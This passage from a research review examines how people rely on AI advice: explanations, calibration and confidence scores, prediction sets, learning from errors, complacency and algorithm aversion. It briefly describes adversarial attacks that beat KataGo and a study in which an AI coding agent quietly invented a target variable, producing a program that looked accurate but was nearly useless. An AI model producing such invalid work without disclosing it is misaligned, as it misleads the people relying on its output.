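The clearest benefit of explanations for clinicians was found in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), a study in which 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each person reviewed every scan three times in separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction and marks on the scan. Rejecting correct advice harmed their performance more than accepting incorrect advice did. The marks led them to reject correct advice less often and improved their performance, especially in difficult cases where there was bleeding.

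*The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), a summary of the results, reports that the AI's advice was right in 80% of cases. When the advice was right and came with marks, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. That would raise the accuracy of a clinician who is otherwise right 70% of the time to about 81%. But the 1.84 figure combines the effects of the prediction and the marks, and it excludes cases where the advice was wrong. Clinicians could have achieved it by agreeing with the AI more often, even if they were no better at recognising its errors.

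The marks may still have helped with checking, because a clinician who has overlooked a small bleed can see it once a mark points to it. The marks did not save a significant amount of time, which is consistent with people examining the marked areas rather than accepting the advice unchecked.

Other clinical experiments are less favourable to explanations. Xu and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation for AI predictions about skin disease (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026). According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), clinicians did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, without similar images, heatmaps or a written explanation. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten sonographers estimated the age of a pregnancy from images. The AI's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5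 days to 15.7, but the effect of explanations varied among them.

A mark on a bleed shows clinicians what they are looking for. A heatmap on a rash may look equally informative, but it shows only which pixels mattered to the AI, and clinicians must still decide whether those pixels should have mattered.

### When the user cannot check

Explanations can influence people who can't check them. In the skin disease study, people without medical training judged whether moles were cancerous. Every kind of explanation made them more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. Written explanations were especially persuasive and made participants more confident even when the AI was wrong. Participants often found vague, generic reasons more convincing.

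This kind of improvement depends entirely on the AI being more accurate than the user. Suppose someone who is right 60% of the time has an AI that is right 90% of the time. If they use the AI's answer in 70% of cases, chosen without regard to whether it is right, and their own in the rest, they are right 81% of the time. If explanations persuade them to use the AI's answer in 90% of cases, their accuracy rises to 87%. With an AI that is right only half the time, equally persuasive explanations would lower their accuracy from 53% to 51%. The user could tell which AI to follow from an honest statement of each one's record, but not from the explanations.

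Fok and Weld accept that a user may have good reason to follow an AI without checking it, for example when the person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%. They also suggest that explanations could be useful where the law requires a human decision, because explanations would make people trust the AI more and so bring their accuracy closer to the AI's. That might work, but the person would exercise less independent judgement than the law presumably intended.

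Some users can check part of an explanation. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a spot outside the lung, a patient who knows where the lungs are has a reason to be suspicious. But the diagnosis may still be right, and an AI may give a sensible-sounding explanation for a wrong diagnosis. The patient also can't make their own diagnosis, so the best response is usually to ask for another opinion or a further test.

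Most of these experiments are only indirect evidence about people using a much stronger system they can't check, because the participants could usually do the task themselves or check at least some of the answers. The non-experts judging moles come closest, and their results suggest that explanations mainly increase deference. The AI was also wrong in at least 13% of cases in every experiment with people described here that reports its accuracy. If an AI is wrong only once in 100 cases and each participant sees 20 cases, researchers need 500 participants to observe reactions to 100 errors.

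## Can a stated confidence do more than an explanation?

A patient who can't judge an AI's reasons for calling a mole harmless may still be able to use its stated confidence. The patient doesn't need to know dermatology to see that a 95% chance of being harmless is more reassuring than a 60% chance. Researchers can also test the number without knowing how the AI arrived at it, by collecting many cases in which it gave 95% and counting how often it was right.

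Confidence is *calibrated* if the stated probabilities match how often the answers are right, so that answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time. *Discrimination* is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A system can have either without the other, and a user who wants to find its errors needs discrimination.

### Scoring ten answers

Suppose an AI gives ten answers, five at 90% confidence and five at 60%:

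| Answers | Confidence | Result | Squared error of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 90% | Right | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 5 | 90% | Wrong | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| 6–7 | 60% | Right | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| 8–10 | 60% | Wrong | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) measures calibration alone. It groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Here the AI was right in 80% of the first group (a gap of 0.1) and 40% of the second (a gap of 0.2), so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

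The *Brier score* is the average of the squared errors in the last column, which is 2.25 / 10 = 0.225. Lower is better for both measures. If the AI had given 60% for all ten answers, its ECE would have been zero, because six of the ten were right. But its Brier score would have risen to 0.24, because the Brier score also reflects discrimination, and giving every answer the same confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

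A third measure, the *area under the curve* (AUC), reflects only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.71 for the ten answers in the table and 0.5, no better than chance, for the AI that always gives 60%.

An AI that outperforms people can be perfectly calibrated and still state confidences that don't help users find its errors. If it is right 98% of the time and always states 98% confidence, a user who checks 100 of its 1,000 answers will find two of the 20 errors on average. Suppose another AI is also right 98% of the time, but states 100% confidence in 900 answers, all of them right, and 80% in the other 100, of which 80 are right. It is just as well calibrated, but a user who checks those 100 answers will find all 20 errors.

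The Brier scores of these two systems, 0.0196 and 0.016, differ little even though the second system is much more useful. As with deferral, users gain from replacing the 100 doubtful answers with their own only if they are right on more than 80% of those cases. The stated confidence only shows where a second opinion or a further test is most worthwhile.

### Where the number comes from

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability it gives to each option's letter. For an open question, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether that answer is true, and read off the probability of "true".

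Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the model the same question many times. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that groups the responses by meaning and uses the largest group's share as the confidence. If 14 of 20 responses give the same diagnosis, the confidence is 70%. This method takes more computation, and it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time.

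The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage. This works even when the developer doesn't give access to the model's probabilities, but the percentage is itself generated text and may not match them. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared stated percentages with these probabilities in five small open models. On hard questions with ten options, the models were right 16–29% of the time. The percentages they stated averaged 60–78 points above their accuracy, and 25–60 points above the probabilities for the same answers. These models overstated their confidence most on the hard questions, and there was no such consistent gap on easier ones.

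Developers can correct biased confidence scores after training through *recalibration*. They compare the model's confidence with its results on questions with known answers, then fit a curve that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy. In the table of ten answers, this would turn 90% into 80% and 60% into 40%. The ECE would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.2, although ten answers are far too few for a reliable correction. The AUC would stay at 0.71 because the order of the answers wouldn't change. Recalibration therefore can't help separate right answers from wrong ones when a system gives them all the same confidence. The correction may also stop working when the questions change.

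### A confidence score that scientists use

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the 3D shapes of proteins, shows how useful a confidence score can be without an explanation. A protein is a chain of amino acids, or *residues*, and AlphaFold gives each residue a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates how closely the predicted distances between that residue and its neighbours would match those found by experiment. AlphaFold learned to estimate this score by comparing its predictions with known structures.

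The public database of AlphaFold's predictions colours each residue by its confidence score, labelling scores above 90 very high and scores below 50 very low. Biologists can build on the high-scoring parts of a prediction and ignore or investigate the rest, without knowing why AlphaFold predicted that shape. A low score is often informative too, because many low-scoring regions have no fixed shape on their own.

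AlphaFold's confidence score works well partly because it varies within a single prediction, so users can see which parts to check, and partly because researchers can test it against many experimental structures. But a score of 90 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right, and a high score applies only to the local structure. AlphaFold can misplace two high-scoring parts of a protein relative to each other, so it provides a separate estimate of that kind of error.

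### How well language models do

Language models answer a much wider range of questions, and their confidence is less dependable. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state the probability that each answer was right. The questions covered spatial reasoning, calculation, the exact words of well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. One human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute per question.

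| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Each question had four options, so someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it was almost as accurate as the volunteer. Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always improve on older ones.

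The best scores are encouraging, but they may be inflated because the test mixes calculations that are easy for most models with questions nobody could answer without having been there. Telling those two apart is easier than telling a right diagnosis from a wrong one. Developers have also released stronger models since.

The problem remains in newer models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. The model stated at least 90% confidence for nearly all its answers, so a user could learn little from differences in its confidence. Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels and was better calibrated.

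A model's stated confidence is especially unreliable on problems that no one has solved. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3% of the problems. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351. Giving every problem a 10.3% chance would have scored about 0.09.

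Part of this gap may come from how the model chose the problems. Anyone who picks the problems that look most solvable will also pick many whose chances they have overestimated. The estimates were still somewhat informative, because the model tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to resolve. Recalibration could correct the general overconfidence, but only after someone had recorded enough successes and failures on similar problems.

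### What readers hear

Most people never see the probability a model assigns to its answer, so they read the answer in ordinary prose and judge for themselves how sure to be. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information is lost between the model's probability and the reader's judgment. In the study, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The multiple-choice questions covered specialist subjects that most participants knew little about, while the short-answer questions were trivia. The researchers chose questions across the range of the models' confidence, so the models were right on only 50–63% of them.

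The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' usual explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the answers. Each answer began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. People responded sensibly to the wording, but they also trusted longer answers more. The extra text didn't help them judge which answers were correct, since the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

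Steyvers and colleagues' remedy was to match the wording to the model's internal probability, so that readers would see "I am not sure" when the probability was low. They simulated this by keeping only the ratings in which the two already matched. People's estimates of whether the AI was right improved in both calibration and discrimination, but their own answers to the questions did not improve. They kept the AI's answer 82% of the time, and when they replaced it they were right in 33% of cases, while the AI would have been right in 39%. They could better recognise a doubtful answer but still couldn't find a better one, and they had no one else to consult in the experiment.

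Readers also differ in how they interpret words like "probably", which one person may take to mean 60% and another 85%. Yeh and colleagues therefore represent each hedging phrase by a range of likely interpretations. Their method recalibrates the model's confidence, looks up phrases that convey roughly that confidence, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. It reduced calibration error by up to 58% on questions like those used to fit it. But AI models stood in for the readers, so it is less clear how well the method would work with people.

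People also infer confidence from cues that weren't intended to convey it. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) ran seven experiments with 52 to 113 people each. In the first, participants watched an agent decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, and rated how confident it seemed. They rated the agent as more confident when it chose faster. They also gave an agent presented as a robot an average rating of 54 out of 100 and one presented as a person 46, although the two behaved identically.

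The difference also appeared in a general-knowledge quiz, but not overall when people had to name the emotion on a face. In another experiment, people changed their own choice more often after advice from an algorithm than after equally good advice from a person. Colombatto and Fleming traced the effect to people's beliefs about ability. When participants had first watched one algorithm do better than another, they still judged the one that had done better to be more confident later, when the two performed equally well.

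These were quick choices, and speed may affect impressions of a chatbot differently. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* describes a study in which people rated answers with the same content more favourably when they arrived after 9 or 20 seconds than after 2. Some users interpreted the delay as thinking. A user who relies on speed could therefore draw opposite conclusions in different settings. In both studies, people's impressions changed even though the quality of the answers stayed the same.

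### Telling users about reliability

A developer can tell users how often a system is right overall, how confident it is in a particular answer, or how it did on similar cases. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared these options in *Beyond Predictions*, a study of 272 people who judged from a short list of facts whether someone earned more than $80,000. The AI was right 80% of the time, and everyone learned after each decision whether their own answer was correct.

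| What people saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, after being told the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The answer and its confidence | 82.5% |
| The answer and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and their averages were slightly above the AI's own 80%. To work out the AI's accuracy on similar people, the researchers trained a second, simpler program on the AI's past mistakes. This program sorted people into groups where the AI did better or worse.

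Telling users a system's overall accuracy can correct a mistaken impression of it, but doesn't help them identify which answers to doubt. In the lie-detection experiment in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people relied on an AI less after learning that it was less accurate than they had expected. When its accuracy matched their expectations, the information made little difference. Stating the true overall accuracy of a system that outperforms people might therefore help users who underrate it, though this experiment didn't test that.

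Information about individual cases can also mislead people. Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's errors so that half came with a suitably low confidence or accuracy figure and half with a misleadingly high one. Compared with participants who saw only the AI's answer, those who also saw its confidence had 39% lower odds of following an error when the confidence was low, but nearly three times the odds when it was high. Participants who instead saw the AI's accuracy on similar people had 45% lower odds when that accuracy was low, but nearly twice the odds when it was high.

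In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for physicians from a 272-person study with these results. They recommend showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases and call this especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The data in *Beyond Predictions* don't support that claim. People followed confident errors more often when they saw similar-case accuracy than when they didn't, and the difference between showing it and showing ordinary confidence was not statistically significant. The participants were also laypeople guessing incomes, so the benefit for physicians has not been tested.

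In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found that confidence labels help people much more when they match whether the advice is right. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with a scripted AI that was right on half of them. Each piece of advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence. When right advice had a high label or wrong advice a low one, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. When the labels were reversed, it rose by only 2, because people accepted wrong advice labelled high and rejected right advice labelled low. The researchers call the helpful labels "calibrated", but they varied something closer to discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right advice from wrong.

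Ventura and colleagues tested a more general warning in their melanoma study. Before starting, one group of participants saw no examples of the AI's predictions, while three others saw confident examples, unconfident examples or both. A fifth group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's prediction even though the mole was the same. This warning had inconsistent effects on how people rated individual predictions and no reliable effect on their trust in the system as a whole. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no detectable difference.

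The set of 15 cases that a participant happened to see explained about 31% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust was calibrated, and the introductions explained about another 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that seeing the system at work matters more than advance information. The comparison may exaggerate the difference because they measured calibration as the distance between people's trust and the AI's performance on those cases, so people who trusted the AI equally would get different scores if its performance differed. The cases explained only about 6% of the variation in trust itself.

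Few studies have compared confidence and explanations directly. In the visual-puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students who saw probabilities were not significantly more accurate than those who read explanations.

### Listing every answer the system can't rule out

A *prediction set* conveys uncertainty without giving a probability. Suppose an AI gives a rash a 55% chance of being eczema, 30% psoriasis, 10% ringworm and 5% something else. It could list the first three instead of naming only eczema. The list would have one diagnosis in a clear case and more in a harder one.

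Developers usually decide what goes on the list by using *conformal prediction*. The developer takes, say, 1,000 past cases with known diagnoses and notes the probability the AI gave to the correct diagnosis in each. If that probability was at least 8% in 900 of them, the AI lists every diagnosis with a probability of 8% or more. About 90% of its lists will then contain the correct diagnosis. This holds even if the AI's probabilities are badly calibrated, provided new cases resemble the old ones.

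The 90% is an average, so the lists may be right more often for common conditions and less often for rare ones. The target also has to be higher than the AI's own accuracy if the developer wants to learn which cases are doubtful. If an AI's first answer is right 98% of the time, it already exceeds a 90% target without listing alternatives. The developer would have to set the target above 98% so that the AI lists alternatives where they are most plausible.

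Experiments suggest that these lists can help in some cases but not in others. In a randomised trial, Cresswell and colleagues (2024) found that people were more accurate with lists that grew and shrank in this way than with fixed-length lists that contained the correct answer equally often. Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared lists of varying length, known as prediction sets, with simpler displays in an image-labelling task. The lists were no better for easy images, and sometimes worse, but they had some advantage for images unlike those the AI had trained on, especially when the lists were short.

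Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) tested how much freedom people should have to depart from the list, in a study of 2,751 participants who also labelled images. Those who had to choose from the list did better than those who could choose something else. This fits the evidence on overrides, since someone who rejects every answer on a good list is usually wrong. But the restriction prevents a doctor from entering the right diagnosis when the list omits it, which is most likely with a patient unlike those in the past cases.

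## Can people learn from experience where a strong system fails?

People who use a system every day may not need a confidence score if they can learn which of its answers to doubt. A radiologist might notice that a program often mistakes scars for tumours and check those scans more carefully. But a strong system makes few errors for its users to learn from, and those errors may not be the ones a person would expect.

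### How long it takes to see an error

Suppose a system is right 99% of the time and its errors fall at random. The chance that a user sees no error in 100 cases is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The user would need to see about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Seeing no errors in 100 cases is also weak evidence that the system is 99% accurate, because a system that is 98% accurate would do the same 13% of the time.

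Finding out where the system fails takes longer still. Suppose it is wrong in 1% of cases, and half of its errors occur in an unusual kind of case that makes up 2% of the work. The system is then wrong in a quarter of those unusual cases. But the user sees such an error only about once in 200 cases overall, and the other errors, scattered over ordinary work, obscure the pattern. A developer with results from thousands of users could find the pattern much sooner, so the system's accuracy on similar past cases can be a better guide than a user's own memory.

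Users also have to find out that an answer was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, point out that outcomes may arrive late, have several causes or never become clear. Someone who follows an AI's career advice and doesn't get the job can't tell whether the advice was bad.

To test how much feedback matters, researchers had students answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI chatbot. In one experiment, the chatbot argued for the right answer in the first four conversations with some students and for the wrong answer in the first four with others. In the fifth, it always argued against an answer that the student had got right and felt sure of. Some students found out the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't. The table shows the share of students whom the chatbot talked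 out of their right answer in the fifth conversation.

| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, students did not learn to trust the reliable chatbot more than the unreliable one (the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). With feedback they did, but this also made the reliable chatbot's one error more persuasive. They had learned how good it was overall, which didn't help them recognise when it was wrong. Learning was also unusually easy here, because the unreliable chatbot was wrong four times in a row.

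People can catch some errors without feedback if they know something about the subject. In two earlier experiments, the first conversations covered questions the students felt sure about. The chatbot persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On questions where students were unsure, it was about as persuasive when wrong as when right.

### Failures in unexpected places

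With so few errors to go on, people generalise from the successes they have seen. This usually works with other people, since someone who can solve a calculus problem can almost certainly add fractions. To study how people generalise about language models, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of people seeing whether one question had been answered correctly and predicting success on another (*Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?*, 2024). People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' abilities did not follow the same pattern. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. People who see a strong model answer well can come to trust it with questions it then gets wrong.

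The board game Go provides an extreme example. Players place stones to surround territory, and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. The best programs have been stronger than any human for years. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a second program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Its most effective strategy was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capture the ring. By 2023, one of the researchers had learned this strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

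KataGo's developer responded by training it on positions of this kind. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The training protected KataGo against the original attacker, but a new one still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched deeply before each move. They also put a program through nine rounds of attack and defence. It rarely lost to attacks from earlier rounds, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% as much computing power won 81% of games against it. Changing the type of neural network did not remove the weakness either.

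Amateurs can easily learn to defend against these attacks, so anyone who had watched KataGo beat strong players would have expected it to defend against them too. People could learn little about the weakness from ordinary games, because it appears in positions that players seldom reach unless they are looking for it. Most users of a Go program will therefore never be affected. We can learn more from this example about what an opponent could find than about how often a doctor or an engineer will meet a strange failure.

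Strong systems are also uneven in everyday work. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the group's criteria on average. Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its staff, including the two that lead its index of benchmark results. Those two were nearly level on the index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on the real tasks. The tasks were few and came from one organisation, but the results show that a benchmark score may reveal little about how well a model does a particular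 job.

The two rounds also show how quickly experience with a model goes out of date. In October, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI performed equally well on these tasks, and a month later Anthropic's was well ahead. A user who had spent months learning an older model's weak points would have had to find out which ones the newer model still had.

The remaining weak points are becoming harder to describe. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* covers a test in which models worked through thousands of emails, transcripts and other files. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* also reports that the gaps in the newest models are no longer mainly simple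 errors or invented facts. People can easily remember "Don't trust it with arithmetic" and tell a colleague, but they have no equally simple rule for a detail missing from a good report.

### When the evidence contradicts the AI

Even immediate feedback may not correct a mistaken belief that an AI has encouraged. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 223 physicians to imagine treating an invented disease with a new drug. Each physician saw 60 patients, half of whom an AI had supposedly classified as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

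The labels were meaningless. In one experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had. In the other, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each type of patient.

| | Drug that works | Drug that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
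| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The labels affected what evidence the physicians collected. When the drug worked, they gave it to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only about three untreated patients for comparison. Their ratings for the highly sensitive patients were close to 70 in both experiments, the same as the percentage who recovered after treatment. They may have judged the drug by how many treated patients recovered, without comparing them with the untreated ones.

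It is less clear that trust in AI was to blame. The study had no comparison group of physicians who worked without labels or with labels from a human expert. An earlier version, with members of the public and labels not explicitly attributed to an AI, had similar results. The physicians might also have assumed that the labels were based on data from far more than 60 patients. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the labels may have been reasonable, since nobody knew anything else about the disease. However, that doesn't explain why physicians rated a useless drug as moderately effective even for patients the AI had called less sensitive. People often make this mistake when most patients would have recovered anyway.

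An AI's answer can also stop people from noticing that they don't know something. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film, and chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

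In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people got 27.5% of answers right without AI and 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. The researchers then paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. Those with AI became more accurate, getting 14–17% right, and consulted it less when they had the choice, but they still declined at most 8% of the questions.

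Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the AI was almost always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone used to getting good answers from AI had reason to expect them here too, and nobody received feedback that could have changed their mind. If the AI had usually been right, answering more questions would have raised people's scores. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people would be equally reluctant to decline to answer in that case. The rise in confidence is still a concern for learning, because people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it and may never discover that it's wrong.

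### Complacency and loss of skill

People tend to check a system less as they come to trust it, which automation researchers call *complacency*. Someone who checks every answer from a system that is right 99% of the time finds one error per 100 answers on average, and might understandably stop checking. But complacency can be reduced. Marcoccia and colleagues cite work by Skitka and colleagues in which making people accountable for accuracy reduced their over-reliance on automated aids.

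In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because a machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check the machine and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't practise, and they struggle to stay attentive when little happens. The first operators of an automated plant may still have skills from running it by hand, but their successors won't. Operators also tend to be left with the difficult failures, so they need more skill than before. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which need human help least often, may require the most operator training.

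Evidence from aviation supports part of this argument. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Casner and colleagues, who found that automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their awareness of the situation and their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Anyone who supervises an AI needs these same kinds of awareness and judgment.

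In medicine, the best-known evidence comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. When working without AI, experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards.

Critics gave several reasons to doubt that the doctors had lost skill. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find. The study covered only 19 doctors and didn't report how long they spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though a small study could easily miss such a change. An earlier randomised trial had found that similar AI didn't improve detection, which makes it less obvious that doctors would come to depend on it.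 The fall in the adenoma detection rate is large enough to take seriously, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate a loss of skill from a change in patients.

Not every tool weakens the skill it replaces. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But students rarely have to catch a calculator's mistakes, so these findings are less reassuring for someone who must supervise an AI.

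People may also fail to understand their work in the first place. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a technology company 30 minutes to build a program that predicts which employees will leave, using an AI agent that could write and run code. The instructions pointed out that the data did not record who had left. Unless a participant intervened, the agent made up a substitute for this information from other columns in the data, then used the same columns to predict it. The resulting program looked about 90% accurate but was almost useless for predicting who would leave. Fifteen participants produced a working model. Eleven of these models contained this error, and none of the participants who built them noticed it.

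Participants who left more of the work to the AI completed more of the task (a correlation of 0.59) but understood less of what they had produced (0.73). Two designers finished everything but scored zero on questions about how their program worked. Participants who had trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their results, but their results were no better than anyone else's.

According to the study's abstract, people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid work, but the evidence for that is weaker. Participants with a good understanding of their work scored 62% for validity and the others 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. The time limit also forced people to choose between finishing the task and understanding it. A single session can't measure loss of skill, and Ma and colleagues present their results as ideas for larger studies to test. Still,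 someone who doesn't know how their program works will find it hard to learn from its failure, even if they later hear that its predictions were wrong.

### Giving up on a better system

People can also react too strongly to an error. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this *algorithm aversion* in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore described an opposite tendency, *algorithm appreciation*, in which people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Both could be true if people expect a lot from algorithms until they see them make mistakes.

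How much an error should lower a user's trust depends on the system's earlier record. Suppose a user thinks a system is equally likely to be 99% or 80% accurate. An error is 20 times as likely from the weaker system, so a user who sees one in the first case should strongly suspect they have the weaker system. But each right answer is about 1.24 times as likely from the stronger system, so about 14 right answers cancel out one error. If the error came after 30 right answers, the odds would still be about 30 to 1 that the system was the stronger one. A user who is right 90% of the time and stopped using the system at that point would probably make ten errors per 100 cases instead of one. They would also stop seeing the right answers that could change their mind.

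Errors on easy cases may damage trust especially badly, because a person who made them would probably be unreliable in general. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI gave advice about images and was right 85% of the time. The researchers warned participants that the AI might do well on images people find hard and miss some that look easy, so that a single mistake wouldn't destroy their trust. Earlier research by Dietvorst and colleagues and by Dreyfuss and Raux suggested that it could. The warning is accurate about many AI systems, but it doesn't help users tell which easy cases the AI will miss.

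More recent evidence suggests that people are slower to abandon chatbots. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students received feedback after each conversation. When the chatbot was right half the time, the share of students who disagreed with it but changed their minds fell from 77% to 54% over four conversations. Yet a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of students in the fifth conversation, when they were unsure of their own answer. In another experiment, people accepted advice from chatbots 83% of the time and from human advisers 65% of the time.

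These chatbots could argue for their answers, while the model in the 2015 experiments only gave forecasts. Jones and colleagues also didn't test how people react when a system that clearly outperforms them makes a rare mistake, so aversion may persist in that case.

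## Can a system teach people what it knows and they do not?

A system that outperforms its users might teach them to do the task better themselves. Teaching them would also be a demanding test of the system's explanations. In most of the experiments described so far, explanations could raise people's scores just by making them agree with the system more often. If researchers teach people with the explanations and then test them on new cases without the system, people do better only if they have learned something.

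### The ultra-strong criterion

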